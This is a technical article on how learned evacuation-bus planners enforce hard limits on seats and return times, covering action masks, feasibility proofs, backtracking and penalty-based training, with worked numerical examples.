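# Hard limits in learned emergency planners: enforcement, replanning and assurance

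## The planning task, its hard limits and the learned planner

Emergency evacuation planning means deciding how people will leave a threatened area, including their routes, vehicles and departure times. Authorities plan for hurricanes, wildfires, floods, landslides and industrial accidents, sometimes weeks ahead and sometimes while the emergency is under way. One branch of this planning covers buses, which carry people without cars and reduce the number of cars on the road.

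A bus plan lists the stops of each bus in order. The established way to compute one is mathematical optimization, in which a general-purpose program called a solver searches for the best plan that satisfies a set of written equations. A learned planner instead learns its rule for choosing the next step from many example problems, and it can propose routes for a whole fleet in about a second. Such planners are fairly new to evacuation. *Recent Advances in Disaster Emergency Response Planning* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed research from 2019 to 2024 and found that evacuation studies used machine learning mostly for evaluation and that it gave little systematic guidance for decisions.

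### A small bus evacuation

In *GREAT-EER* (Lischka and Kulcsár, 2026), people wait at known pickup points. Buses start from a shelter, collect people until the seats are full or time runs short, bring them back and, if enough time remains, go out again. Every bus must be back by a latest return time, because its crew would otherwise be in danger. The aim is to maximize the evacuation quota, the share of people at the pickup points whom the buses bring to safety. Lischka and Kulcsár assume that everyone else drives to safety, but they want few people to do so because car traffic blocked highways all over Florida for days during Hurricane Irma in 2017. The assumption fails for people without a car, so a pickup point that the plan leaves out may still have people waiting when time runs out.

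In a simple example of these limits, one bus has 10 seats and must be back at the shelter S within 60 minutes. Twenty people wait at four points, and the bus takes either everyone at a point or no one. Driving times, in minutes, are the same in both directions.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From S | 10 | 15 | 12 | 20 |
| From A | – | 8 | 18 | 17 |
| From B | 8 | – | 20 | 9 |
| From C | 18 | 20 | – | 22 |
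| From D | 17 | 9 | 22 | – |
| People waiting | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The bus can carry any one group per trip, or one of the pairs A and B, A and C, A and D, or B and D. The best plan, found by trying the combinations by hand, is S-A-B-S-C-S. The first trip takes 10 + 8 + 15 = 33 minutes and brings 9 people, and the second takes 24 minutes and brings 6. The plan therefore brings 15 of the 20 people in 57 minutes, a quota of 75%. Fetching B and D together and then C would bring 16 people but take 68 minutes, and bringing all 20 would take at least 84 minutes.

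Lischka and Kulcsár use a simple rule of thumb as a baseline, and it does badly here. The bus always drives to the point that offers the most people per minute of driving, among those that still fit. From S that point is C, with 6 people for 12 minutes. Then only the 4 people at A still fit, so the bus fetches them and returns after 40 minutes with every seat taken. No other round trip fits into the remaining 20 minutes, so the bus brings back 10 people instead of 15.

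### Hard and soft constraints, and two senses of "feasible"

The 10 seats and the 60 minutes are hard constraints, limits that a plan may never break. A plan that leaves a bus in the danger zone at minute 61 is unacceptable, however many extra passengers it carries. A soft constraint is a preference that the planner may trade against other goals. Lischka and Kulcsár mention a planner by Tang and colleagues that reroutes public transport in an evacuation and is penalized for treating evacuees unequally, so a large enough saving in time can outweigh some inequality.

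A hard limit can rest on an estimate. *Large-Scale Zone-Based Evacuation Planning* (Hasan and Van Hentenryck, 2020) derives the deadline for each residential zone from the hour at which its roads become impassable. In its sample scenario, the last road out of a zone closes at 13:00, so everyone must have left by then. The plan may not break that deadline, even though the hour depends on a forecast of how fast the water will rise. Lischka and Kulcsár allow a latest pickup time at individual points because some people are unwilling to wait long and will take their own car. Their planner treats this time as a hard constraint, although a bus that misses it would find an empty stop and lose only time.

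A plan is feasible if it breaks no hard constraint. Under the planner's estimates, S-A-B-S-C-S is feasible, with 3 minutes of spare time (the gap between the expected finish and the deadline), but whether it is feasible in the real event depends on the roads that day. If every drive takes a tenth longer than estimated, the plan takes 62.7 minutes and the bus returns late with six people aboard, even though the program's arithmetic was correct.

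Estimates can be off by much more than a tenth. In *Simulation-Assisted Optimization for Large-Scale Evacuation Planning with Congestion-Dependent Delays*, Islam, Chen and colleagues (2022) planned a car evacuation of Harris County, Texas, first with a fixed travel time for each road and then with delays from a traffic simulation. The estimate of when the evacuation would finish was off by 76% with fixed times and by 6% with the simulated delays. These figures do not transfer directly to a few buses, because a mass departure by car is about the worst case for congestion and the estimates were themselves checked against a simulation, but buses use the same roads. The San Francisco travel times in Lischka and Kulcsár's tests come from road lengths and speed limits alone, so a feasible plan in their basic tests is one that would work without traffic.

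### The Bus Evacuation Orienteering Problem

In the orienteering problem, one traveller collects as much prize value as possible from scattered points within a time limit. Lischka and Kulcsár extend it to several buses that have limited seats and can make repeated trips, and call the result the Bus Evacuation Orienteering Problem (BEOP).

Let a trip $r$ be one round from the shelter and back. The variable $y_i^r$ is 1 if trip $r$ picks up the $p_i$ people at point $i$, and 0 if it does not. The objective is the number of people who reach the shelter by bus:

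$$\max \sum_{r}\sum_{i} p_i\, y_i^r$$

No point may belong to more than one trip. The group at point $i$ needs $d_i$ seats, normally one per person, and a bus has $C$ seats, so for every trip

$$\sum_{i} d_i\, y_i^r \le C .$$

Seats become free again at the shelter, which is why this limit applies to each trip separately. Time does not come back. Write $t_{ij}$ for the driving time from $i$ to $j$, let $x_{ij}^r$ be 1 if trip $r$ includes that drive, and let $R_k$ be all the trips of bus $k$. With $T$ as the latest return time, every bus must satisfy

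$$\sum_{r \in R_k}\;\sum_{i \ne j} t_{ij}\, x_{ij}^r \le T .$$

Summing the time over all of a bus's trips affects how many buses are needed. In the example, a trip covering A and C takes 40 minutes, and one covering B and D takes 44. Two buses could therefore bring everyone within the hour, but a single bus would need 84 minutes.

Pickup deadlines require a clock. If $s_i^r$ is the time at which trip $r$ reaches point $i$, and $f_i$ is the latest pickup time there, then

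$$s_i^r \le f_i , \qquad s_j^r \ge s_i^r + t_{ij} - M\,(1 - x_{ij}^r) .$$

The second inequality requires a bus that drives from $i$ to $j$ to arrive at least $t_{ij}$ minutes after it was at $i$. For drives that the trip does not include, the large constant $M$ (ten times $T$) makes the inequality true automatically. A bus's first trip starts at time zero, and each later trip starts at the total driving time of the trips before it.

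The order of the trips can matter even when it does not change the total time. The example has no pickup deadlines, but suppose the people at C would wait only 40 minutes. With the plan S-A-B-S-C-S, the bus reaches them at minute 45, which is too late. In the opposite order, S-C-S-A-B-S, it reaches them at minute 12 and still finishes at minute 57.

Boarding takes no time in this model. Lischka and Kulcsár left out loading times for simplicity and describe adding them as an easy extension. In the example, the 3 spare minutes would have to cover boarding at three stops and unloading between the trips.

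### Why the best plan is hard to find

A person can plan a route through four points with pencil and paper. With twenty points, a bus could visit all of them in about 2.4 × 10^18 different orders, not counting routes that skip some.

Good solvers avoid most of this search, but no known method avoids enough of it in every case. Lischka and Kulcsár prove that the BEOP is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would yield quick methods for every problem in NP.

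The proof starts from the ordinary orienteering problem, which is known to be NP-hard. Any such problem with $n$ points can be turned into a BEOP with the same prizes and time limit, in which one bus has $n$ seats and each point needs one seat. The bus cannot run out of seats, so it never needs to visit the shelter partway through its route. If a solution includes such a visit anyway, that visit can be removed, because the direct drive between two points is never longer than the detour. The remaining route solves the orienteering problem. A quick method for the BEOP would therefore solve the orienteering problem quickly too.

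Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, gives the usual reasons: many people have looked for a quick method for the logic problem SAT without finding one, and finding one would make every problem in NP quick to solve. Doubting that a quick method exists is weaker than the common claim that NP-hard problems "need exponential time". *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the same blog, recounts how OpenAI in October 2026 refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the restricted version 3-SAT needs exponential time. Evacuation planners gain nothing from the refutation for now. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

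NP-hardness describes the worst cases as problems grow, so a particular evacuation can still be easy to plan, as some of the solver times below show. Planning for a whole region, though, is hard in practice. Hasan and Van Hentenryck could not solve their full model for the Hawkesbury-Nepean area near Sydney, a network with about 30,000 nodes once they had copied each place for every time step, so they had to choose routes and departure times separately. For the related problem of routing and scheduling cars, Islam and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to approximate the best plan to within a factor that grows with the logarithm of the network's size. That result does not automatically apply to buses.

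### How a learned planner is trained and used

Lischka and Kulcsár's planner, also called GREAT-EER, is not guaranteed to find the best plan. Its training starts with many invented problems. To create them, Lischka and Kulcsár took the road map of San Francisco, with about 10,000 intersections, and chose pickup points at random, favouring places where taxi trips often began or ended. They put one to five people at each point, gave up to 30% of the points a pickup deadline, and varied the number of buses, the seats and the time limit. One version trained on 25,000 problems with 100 pickup points each. A smaller version, for 20 points, trained on ten sets of 25,000 problems. Training each version took about eight hours. The test problems used intersections in the same city that did not occur in training.

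The policy, the trained rule that maps the current situation to the next step, is a neural network with about 1.4 million adjustable numbers. Its inputs are the driving times between all points, the number of people at each point, any pickup deadlines and the state of the plan so far: where the bus is, how many seats are taken, how much time is left, which points have been visited and how many buses remain. The network outputs a probability for each possible next stop, and a filter called an action mask sets that probability to zero if the stop would break a constraint. The program selects a stop, updates the state and runs the network again. When no further round trip fits into a bus's remaining time, the program moves on to the next bus.

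In the example, a policy that finds the best plan takes five such steps. At S, all four points are open. The program selects A, which leaves 6 seats and 50 minutes, and then B, which leaves 1 seat and 42 minutes. No remaining group fits in one seat, so the bus returns to S with 27 minutes left. That is too little time for D, so the program selects C, and the fifth step brings the bus back to S.

An untrained network would choose its stops more or less at random. Training improves its choices using a reward, which is the number of people the finished plan brings to the shelter. The program attempts each training problem many times, with a different first stop each time, and compares each attempt with the average. The network needs no example plans to imitate, which suits a problem where good plans take a lot of computation to find.

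Suppose the four attempts on the example start at A, B, C and D and bring 15, 15, 10 and 10 people, an average of 12.5. Training then adjusts the network to make the choices in the first two attempts slightly more probable and those in the other two slightly less. Because the reward comes only at the end, training, unlike the greedy rule, corrects for steps that look good at the time but leave the bus with minutes it cannot use, as with C followed by A.

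The network no longer changes once the planner is in use. The program still builds many plans for each problem, using different first stops and scaling all travel times up or down, and outputs the best. It can do this only before departure. Once a bus is on the road, the program can make only one attempt, and Lischka and Kulcsár tested this case separately.

### What the speed is worth

Lischka and Kulcsár compared the 20-point planner with Gurobi, a commercial exact solver, in 16 settings with ten random problems each. The settings had one or two buses, 20 or 40 seats, half an hour or an hour, and some or no pickup deadlines. On a laptop, the planner took about 0.4 seconds to solve all ten problems in a setting. The solver ran on 64 processor cores with a limit of 30 minutes per problem, and took up to 14,560 seconds, or roughly four hours, for ten problems. The planner's quota was never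 more than 2.3 percentage points below the solver's. The greedy rule took only a few thousandths of a second, but in some settings its quota was about 12 percentage points below the planner's.

The four hours make the learned planner's advantage look larger than it is. With two buses and a full hour, the solver found plans that bring everyone and needed only 4 to 7 seconds for ten problems. When Lischka and Kulcsár cut the solver's time limit from 30 minutes to one and started it from the greedy plan, it lost at most 1.4 points of quota. In seven of the eight one-bus settings, the one-minute solver still beat the learned planner. Much of the long running time evidently went into looking for small improvements or trying to prove that none existed.

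That proof has some value because the solver also reports an upper bound on what any plan could achieve, and the learned planner cannot. But with one bus, 20 seats and half an hour, the solver on average could not rule out a plan that brings 28% more people than its own.

For 20 points, an authority that can wait a minute could therefore use the solver. The case for learning is stronger with 100 points. In one San Francisco example with three 50-seat buses and an hour and a half, the planner reached a quota of 94.4% in one second, while the solver, starting from nothing, reached 88.2% in 24 hours. When given the planner's routes as a starting point, the solver raised the quota to 95.1% in ten minutes. This is a single example, but it shows why fast planners have attracted interest for years.

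The planner is also fast enough for analyses that would be impractical with a slow method. On a graphics processor, it solves 50 problems with 100 points in 3 seconds, so it can test 50 possible shelters after a fire cuts off the first choice. An authority can also use it before an emergency to decide how large a fleet it needs. In the San Francisco tests, bringing 60% of the people to safety within half an hour required at least three buses with 40 to 50 seats.

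Similar learned planners exist for other emergency tasks. For ambulances, Rautenstrauß and Schiffer (2025), in *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services*, trained a policy that decides which vehicle answers a call and where it waits afterwards. On San Francisco emergency-call data, the policy cut the mean response time by up to 30% against current practice. In relief delivery, which Pu and colleagues include in their survey, the planner routes trucks or drones that carry supplies to the affected area. For evacuating a building during a shooting, Perkins and Chakraborty (2026), in *GPEvac*, compute in about 15 milliseconds which way people should leave each room. These directions could appear on exit signs with changeable arrows, which *Capacity Based Evacuation with Dynamic Exit Signs* (2013) describes.

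## Blocking infeasible steps while the plan is built

Most learned route planners enforce hard constraints with an action mask, which tests possible steps as the planner builds the plan and blocks any that fail. A mask with the right test can guarantee a plan that is feasible under the planner's own estimates. For some evacuation tasks, though, nobody knows a fast test that guarantees this.

### From scores to probabilities

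At each step, the policy gives every possible next stop $i$ a score $z_i$, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the mask allows stop $i$ and 0 if it does not. The probability of stop $i$ is then

$$p_i = \frac{m_i\, e^{z_i}}{\sum_j m_j\, e^{z_j}} .$$

A forbidden stop gets a probability of zero, and the other probabilities increase so that they add up to one. In practice, programmers usually replace the forbidden stop's score with a large negative number, which makes its probability vanishingly small. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes this method.

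Suppose the bus in the worked example has driven to C first and has 6 people aboard. The policy's scores are 2 for B, 1 for A, 1 for D and 0 for returning to S. Without a mask, B would get a probability of 53%, A and D 20% each, and S 7%. But only 4 seats are free, and 5 people are waiting at each of B and D. The mask removes both points, which leaves A with 73% and S with 27%.

S is the better step, because adding A now would repeat the greedy rule's mistake and bring 10 people instead of 15. The mask allows both steps because both are feasible, so the policy has to learn which one is better.

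The mask also affects how the policy learns. Training adjusts the scores according to how strongly each one influences the probability of the step that the program chose. If it chose stop $a$, that influence is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_a}{\partial z_i} = \mathbb{1}[i=a] - p_i ,$$

where the first term is 1 for the chosen stop and 0 for all others. For a forbidden stop both terms are zero, so this step of the training leaves its score alone. Huang and Ontañón prove that the resulting updates are still valid for this kind of training. There is a side effect, though, which *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) describes for factory schedules: training pushes down the score of a poor but valid step, and does nothing to the score of an invalid one. A network trained under a mask has therefore had no direct training against forbidden steps,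 and the mask has to stay on when the planner is in use.

### The return-trip test

The bus planner of Lischka and Kulcsár uses a simple rule. Let the bus be at point $v$ with $\lambda$ seats taken after $\tau$ minutes, and let 0 stand for the shelter. The mask allows pickup point $j$ only if no bus has visited it yet and

$$\lambda + d_j \le C , \qquad \tau + t_{vj} + t_{j0} \le T .$$

The first inequality checks the seats. The second adds up the time already spent, the trip to $j$ and the trip from there back to the shelter, and compares the sum with the latest return time. The mask never blocks the shelter itself. Planners for the ordinary orienteering problem have used similar masks for years. The planner in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2018) tracked the remaining route length and masked any point that the traveller had visited or could no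 longer visit within that length. It never masked the starting point.

The test gives the following results for the plan S-A-B-S-C-S. The minutes in brackets show when the bus would get back to S if it drove to that point and then returned directly.

| Bus at | Minute | People aboard | Allowed pickups | Blocked pickups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0 | A (20), B (30), C (24), D (40) | none |
| A | 10 | 4 | B (33), C (40), D (47) | none |
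| B | 18 | 9 | none | C (needs 15 seats), D (needs 14 seats) |
| S | 33 | 0 | C (57) | D (73) |
| C | 45 | 6 | none | D (needs 11 seats; 87) |
| S | 57 | 0 | none | D (97) |

After A and B, the bus has too few seats left for either C or D. It would have enough time for either, since it could be back from C at minute 50 or from D at minute 47. After the first return, D fails on time, at 73 minutes, while C passes at 57.

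Lischka and Kulcsár's formal definition of the allowed steps leaves out the pickup deadlines, although their greedy baseline does test them. This test requires one more inequality, $\tau + t_{vj} \le f_j$. With the 40-minute deadline at C from the earlier example, the inequality would block C at minute 33, and the bus would finish with 9 people instead of 15, but the plan would still be feasible.

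### Why the bus can always get home

A planner has recursive feasibility if every permitted step leaves at least one feasible way to finish. The return-trip test provides this when the travel times are known, and a short induction proves it. The claim is that after every step the bus has no more people aboard than seats, and could still drive straight home in time:

$$\lambda \le C , \qquad \tau + t_{v0} \le T .$$

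At minute zero the bus stands empty at the shelter, so both inequalities hold. Suppose they hold at some point $v$. The next step leads either to a pickup point or to the shelter.

If the bus drives to pickup point $j$, its load becomes $\lambda + d_j$ and the time becomes $\tau + t_{vj}$. The mask allows $j$ only if this load is at most $C$ and this time plus $t_{j0}$ is at most $T$, so both inequalities hold at $j$. If the bus drives to the shelter, it arrives at $\tau + t_{v0}$, which is at most $T$ by assumption, and everyone gets off. The claim therefore holds after every step. Because the mask never blocks the shelter, the bus can always finish the plan feasibly by driving there.

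Planning also ends, because the number of pickup points is finite and the program moves to the next bus when no further round trip fits. With several buses, the argument applies to each separately.

The proof does not depend on the neural network. A policy that chose at random among the allowed stops would also bring every bus back on time, though it would carry fewer people.

The proof depends on accurate times in the test. The model assumes, for example, that boarding takes no time. If every pickup took two minutes, the first trip would end at minute 37 and the bus would return from C at minute 63, but a mask that ignores boarding would still allow C. Adding the two minutes to the inequality restores the guarantee. Uncertain driving times are harder to handle because nobody knows the correct values in advance.

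If the mask left out the return trip and tested only whether the bus reaches the next stop by minute 60, it would fail even if every number were exact. At minute 33, it would allow D, because the bus gets there at minute 53. The bus would pick up five people and then need another 20 minutes to return to the shelter, so at minute 60 it would still be 13 minutes away. No choice at D could prevent this, because the error was the earlier decision to go there, which broke no limit at the time.

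The return-trip test also blocks only stops that would make the bus late whatever route it took afterwards, because no detour gets a bus home sooner than the direct drive. For seats and return time, the mask therefore blocks a step only when no feasible finish exists. *LMask* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses this as the general definition of an exact mask, which allows a next stop if and only if some feasible plan could continue from it.

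### Optional and compulsory stops

The induction works because every pickup is optional, so the bus can skip the remaining pickups and go home at any time. Suppose instead that the bus must collect everyone, and that it has 65 minutes and 20 seats, enough for all the people. Only the route S-A-B-D-C-S and its reverse meet the time limit, at 61 minutes each. Every other order takes at least 67 minutes.

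The return-trip test does not detect this. It allows B as the first stop, since the bus could be home by minute 30. But the quickest route that starts with B and includes everyone takes 71 minutes. To block B, the mask would have to rule out all six orders of A, C and D after it as too slow.

A computer can try all six orders of three stops, but not every order of a hundred. Deciding whether any order meets the time limit is the yes-or-no form of the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard. A plan can also fail by missing the deadline of an individual stop. Bi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Handle Complex Constraints for Vehicle Routing Problems*, give an example with four places. After the first two, the vehicle can reach either of the others in time, but one closes at time 4 and the other at time 6. If it goes first to the one that closes at 6, it can no longer reach the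 other in time. An ordinary mask allows this because it checks only the next stop. An exact mask would have to solve the rest of the problem at every step, and Bi and colleagues point out that computing it is NP-hard.

They add that the difficulty is less serious with several vehicles, because another one can leave at time zero and cover the stops the first has missed. An authority can rely on this only if it has a spare bus.

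"Bring as many people as possible" is therefore easier to guarantee than "bring everyone", but the guarantee covers less. In the Bus Evacuation Orienteering Problem, a plan is feasible even if no bus ever leaves the shelter. The mask protects crews and passengers from a late return, but it does not protect people at points the plan leaves out. When every pickup is compulsory, there may be no feasible plan. The original 10-seat bus needs at least 84 minutes to bring everyone, so with a 60-minute limit the only correct output is that no plan exists.

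Many real tasks probably mix compulsory and optional stops. An authority might require a visit to one hospital and treat all other stops as optional. If a trip to the hospital and back fits at the start, the mask can reserve time for that trip and seats for the patients. Until the bus has visited the hospital, the hospital replaces the shelter as the stop that is always available, and the shelter has to pass a test like any other stop. The induction then works as before. A few compulsory stops are still manageable, because five stops have only 120 possible orders, but the number of orders grows quickly as stops are added.

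### Looking ahead and backing up

For problems with many compulsory stops, researchers have turned to quick but inexact masks. The mask that Bi and colleagues proposed in 2024 checks one step further ahead than usual, blocking a stop if going there would make any other unvisited stop unreachable on the next drive. This prevents the mistake in their example with four places. It would not prevent the mistake of starting with B in the 65-minute example, because after B the bus still has time to reach any one of the other points and get home, but not to visit them all.

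The test results show the same weakness. Bi and colleagues tested their learned planner on 10,000 hard problems in which one vehicle must visit 100 stops, each within a time window. Without the look-ahead, the planner found no feasible route for any of them. With it, the planner still failed on 16.27% after eight attempts at each problem. Nearly all the problems had feasible routes, since a conventional solver failed on only 0.07%. However, the solver took 1.4 days for the whole set, while the planner took 48 seconds. Looking two steps ahead lowered the planner's failure rate only to 12.88% and raised its time to 35 minutes.

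In a second version, an additional part of the network learns to predict the look-ahead mask, which saves computation during training. This version failed on 6.48% of the problems. Up to 20 stops were forbidden for every one allowed, and until Bi and colleagues corrected for this imbalance, the network could learn to predict "forbidden" every time, which left no feasible plan. Both versions make a feasible plan more likely but do not guarantee one.

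Li and colleagues added backtracking. Their program starts with a quick, inexact mask and builds a route as usual. When the mask allows no further stop, the program goes back one step, forbids the stop it just left and tries another. In the 65-minute example, it might begin with B, hit repeated dead ends, and eventually return to S and rule out B as the first stop.

Li and colleagues prove that if a feasible route exists and the program may back up without limit, every route it produces is feasible. This is essentially the guarantee of an exhaustive search, and in the worst case the program takes as long as one. In practice, they limit how often it may back up. If it reaches another dead end after using up that limit, it drops the mask there and allows all unvisited stops so that it can complete a route, although that route may break a constraint.

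A budget removes the guarantee, but failures were rare in tests. On hard problems with 100 stops and time windows, every route was feasible, and the whole test set took 18 seconds. In another task, a ship must visit 100 ports, and each port limits how heavily loaded the ship may be when it arrives. The program failed to find a feasible route for 0.26% of the hard problems in that task.

An emergency planner would be safer if it stopped and reported a failure when the budget ran out, instead of dropping the mask. Every plan it produced would then be feasible, but the authority would sometimes get no plan and would need a backup plan ready.

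### What strict masks cost in training

A planner can obey its mask at every step and still plan badly. For example, in an early application to disaster relief, *Expanding Reinforcement Learning Modeling Capabilities in Emergency Supply Distribution via Action Masking*, Milani, Arnold and colleagues trained a program to divide supplies from one hub among three to five locations over six periods. The mask removes every allocation whose total exceeds the hub's stock. The program can always send nothing, so the stock limit never leaves it without a permitted action.

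The trained program's plans were good only on the smallest problems. With three locations and the smallest stock, its costs were 5% lower than those of a greedy rule that looks two periods ahead. With five locations they were 33% higher, and even a greedy rule that looks only one period ahead did much better than the program. Milani and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing number of situations the program would have to visit in training. The five-location problem has about 118,000 possible situations, with up to 432 allocations each.

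The mask probably did not cause the problem in that case, but it can contribute in others. *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* (Bi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied delivery routes with four kinds of limits: vehicle capacity, route length, time windows, and backhauls, which are goods that the vehicles collect from customers. A mask for these limits is easy to compute, but it removed more than 60% of the stops from consideration.

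Bi and colleagues trained the same kind of network with and without this mask. The version without it was penalized for breaking limits instead, and was blocked only from visiting a stop twice. They compared both networks with OR-Tools, a widely used open-source solver. With 100 stops, the network trained with the mask produced routes 7.0% longer than the solver's, while the other network's routes were 1.6% shorter than the solver's. With 50 stops, training without the mask reduced the gap to the solver from 9.2% to 2.3%. The final plans were feasible in all these tests.

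The likely reason is that a strict mask leaves the program too little to explore. The program improved faster when trained with the mask, but it levelled off early at a mediocre result and ended up worse than when trained without it. Bi and colleagues cite earlier research in which policies also became too conservative when a mask removed too many options.

The penalty alone did not make every plan feasible, so in their full method Bi and colleagues improve each plan in a few quick rounds and then construct it again with the mask switched on. In the better of two versions, with 100 stops, 3.1% of the newly built plans were infeasible, 1.9% after the improvement and none after the masked reconstruction. The routes were 2.9% shorter than the solver's before this last step and 2.4% shorter afterwards. Guaranteeing feasibility thus made the routes longer by roughly half a percentage point, perhaps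 a little less or more, because the 2.9% average leaves out the infeasible plans.

An authority can therefore accept a planner that was allowed to break the limits in training, as long as an exact mask controls the final construction. The method does not help where an exact mask is impractical, as with a single vehicle and compulsory time windows, because the final construction can run into the same dead ends as the first.

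Removing the mask does not always help, either. When vehicle capacity was the only limit, Bi and colleagues' routes were 0.86% longer than the best conventional solver's with the mask and 0.92% longer without it. The bus problem has more limits than this but fewer than the delivery problem. Lischka and Kulcsár trained with the mask on, and their 20-point planner still came close to the solver's quota, so the mask probably did little harm there. It could do more harm with 100 points, and training a second network without it would be an easy way to check.

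### Learned masks for each constraint

In *JAMPR+/L2D*, a planner for pickups and deliveries with time windows, "mask" means something weaker. Soroka and Meshcheryakov (2026) give each kind of constraint its own list of learned numbers between 0 and 1, with one number per stop. The program multiplies the policy's probabilities by only the lists for the constraints that apply to the problem.

The advantage is that when travel times change substantially, Soroka and Meshcheryakov can retrain the lists without changing the rest of the network. For problems with 200 stops, this took 10 minutes instead of 14 days, and on data from real deliveries it eliminated a 2% gap in route length.

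These masks do not guarantee feasibility, because a learned number can be close to zero without being zero. Soroka and Meshcheryakov call the technique "soft action masking". In the earlier example, the bus is at C with 6 people aboard. If the mask multiplied the probabilities of B and D by 0.01 instead of by zero, the program would still overload the bus in 2.6% of cases at that single step.

A second weakness is that Soroka and Meshcheryakov define the mask as one fixed number per stop, although whether a stop is allowed depends on the situation. In the worked example, D is allowed at minute 0 and forbidden at minute 33, and one fixed number cannot represent both.

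JAMPR+/L2D compensates for this by building many routes and keeping the best feasible one. This works if at least one route is feasible, but Soroka and Meshcheryakov do not prove that one will be, or report how often none is. A planner can avoid this risk for limits on seats and return time, because checking them exactly takes only a few additions and comparisons per stop. It can rank the stops using learned scores and then remove those that fail the exact check.

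## Penalties in training and repair of finished plans

Where no fast exact mask exists, researchers can instead deduct a penalty from the training reward whenever a plan breaks a limit, or have a program repair the finished plan. Penalties make infeasible plans rarer but do not eliminate them. Repair fixes most of the infeasible plans that remain, and can fix all of them when every stop is optional.

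### A limit on the average

Researchers call training by trial and reward reinforcement learning. Its usual model for tasks with limits is the constrained Markov decision process. In the definition that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, use, the model lists the possible situations, the steps available in each and the probability of every next situation. Each step $t$ earns a reward $r_t$ and incurs a cost $c_t$, which measures the behaviour to be limited. With a budget $b$ for the total cost, and leaving out a factor that makes later steps count less, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

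$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le b .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the average over everything that can happen under the policy. The Lagrangian form of the problem replaces the budget with a weight $w$ on the cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{w \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] - w\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] - b\Big) .$$

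For any fixed $w$, this is ordinary training with the reward $r_t - w\,c_t$, so each unit of cost lowers the reward by $w$. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the weight as the penalty for a violation.

The budget applies to an average, so individual plans can exceed it. Suppose the bus in the worked example has a budget of 60 minutes of driving time. The best policy under this rule chooses at random between two plans. Eight times out of nine, it takes S-A-B-S-C-S, which brings 15 people in 57 minutes. Otherwise it brings all 20 people in 84 minutes. The average is exactly 60 minutes and about 15.6 people, but on average one bus in nine returns 24 minutes late.

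A better cost counts only the minutes after the deadline. If its budget is zero, every plan must be on time, because an early return can't offset a late one. Bi and colleagues (2026) define their routing problems this way. However, training rarely brings this cost to exactly zero, and many methods allow a positive budget from the start.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give an example with a cost budget of 25. If 90 of 100 runs have a cost of 0 and the other ten have a cost of 100, the average is 10, well within the budget, although one run in ten has four times the allowed cost. They found the same pattern in policies trained to steer a simulated robot past hazards. One method had an average cost of 19, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139. It also did the task badly, with a reward of 2.9 when other methods reached about 25.

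*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns in its definition of safety that a limit on expected cost does not guarantee that every run stays within that limit. Testers can also only estimate the expected cost, because they observe a finite number of runs.

The average cost is easier to interpret if the cost is 1 for a late plan and 0 for any other, because it then equals the probability that a plan is late. A budget of 0.01 allows at most a 1% chance of lateness. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for systems that could become unsafe at any of many steps. A suitable limit on the average number of unsafe steps also limits the probability that a run has any. An authority can at least debate a limit on probability, but such a limit is weaker than a hard constraint, which allows no late plans.

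### The price of a late return

Kushwaha and colleagues describe one standard way to represent a hard limit, as a failure state that the process cannot leave and that carries a heavy penalty. Lischka and Kulcsár use a milder version when they train their bus planner for uncertain travel times. In that setting, the action mask relies on expected times, so a bus can still return late if a trip takes longer. A plan that ends with a late return earns a reward of zero, which is meant to teach the policy to avoid risky moves.

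The zero reward discourages risk only above a certain level. Suppose a bus on its first trip has 45 people aboard and could add a stop where 5 people are waiting. If it drives home now, it will certainly be on time and the reward is 45. If it adds the stop, the reward is 50 if it is on time and zero if it is late. With a probability $q$ of being late, the expected reward is $50(1-q)$, which is more than 45 whenever $q$ is below 5/50, or 10%. A policy that maximizes expected reward would therefore add the stop even at a 9% risk of bringing 50 people back late to collect 5 more.

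The acceptable risk depends on how many people the bus has collected so far, including those already at the shelter, because a late return cancels the reward for all of them. In the worked example, the bus has delivered 9 people by minute 33 and could fetch 6 more from C, so the same calculation gives a risk threshold of 6/15, or 40%. A bus that has already delivered 100 people and has 45 aboard would add a stop with 5 people only if the risk were below 5/150, or about 3%. These differences arise only from the way the reward counts people, and nothing about the danger to the people aboard justifies them.

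A larger penalty lowers the threshold. Let $a$ be the number of people collected so far, $g$ the number at the extra stop and $L$ an additional deduction for a late return. Adding the stop has the higher expected reward if

$$(1-q)(a+g) - qL > a, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad q < \frac{g}{a+g+L} .$$

For the bus with 45 people aboard, this gives the following thresholds.

| Additional deduction for a late return | Risk below which the policy adds the stop |
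|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 50 | 5% |
| 450 | 1% |
| 4,950 | 0.1% |

No finite penalty lowers the threshold to zero, because the policy still allows lateness whenever the extra passengers add more to the reward than the penalty deducts.

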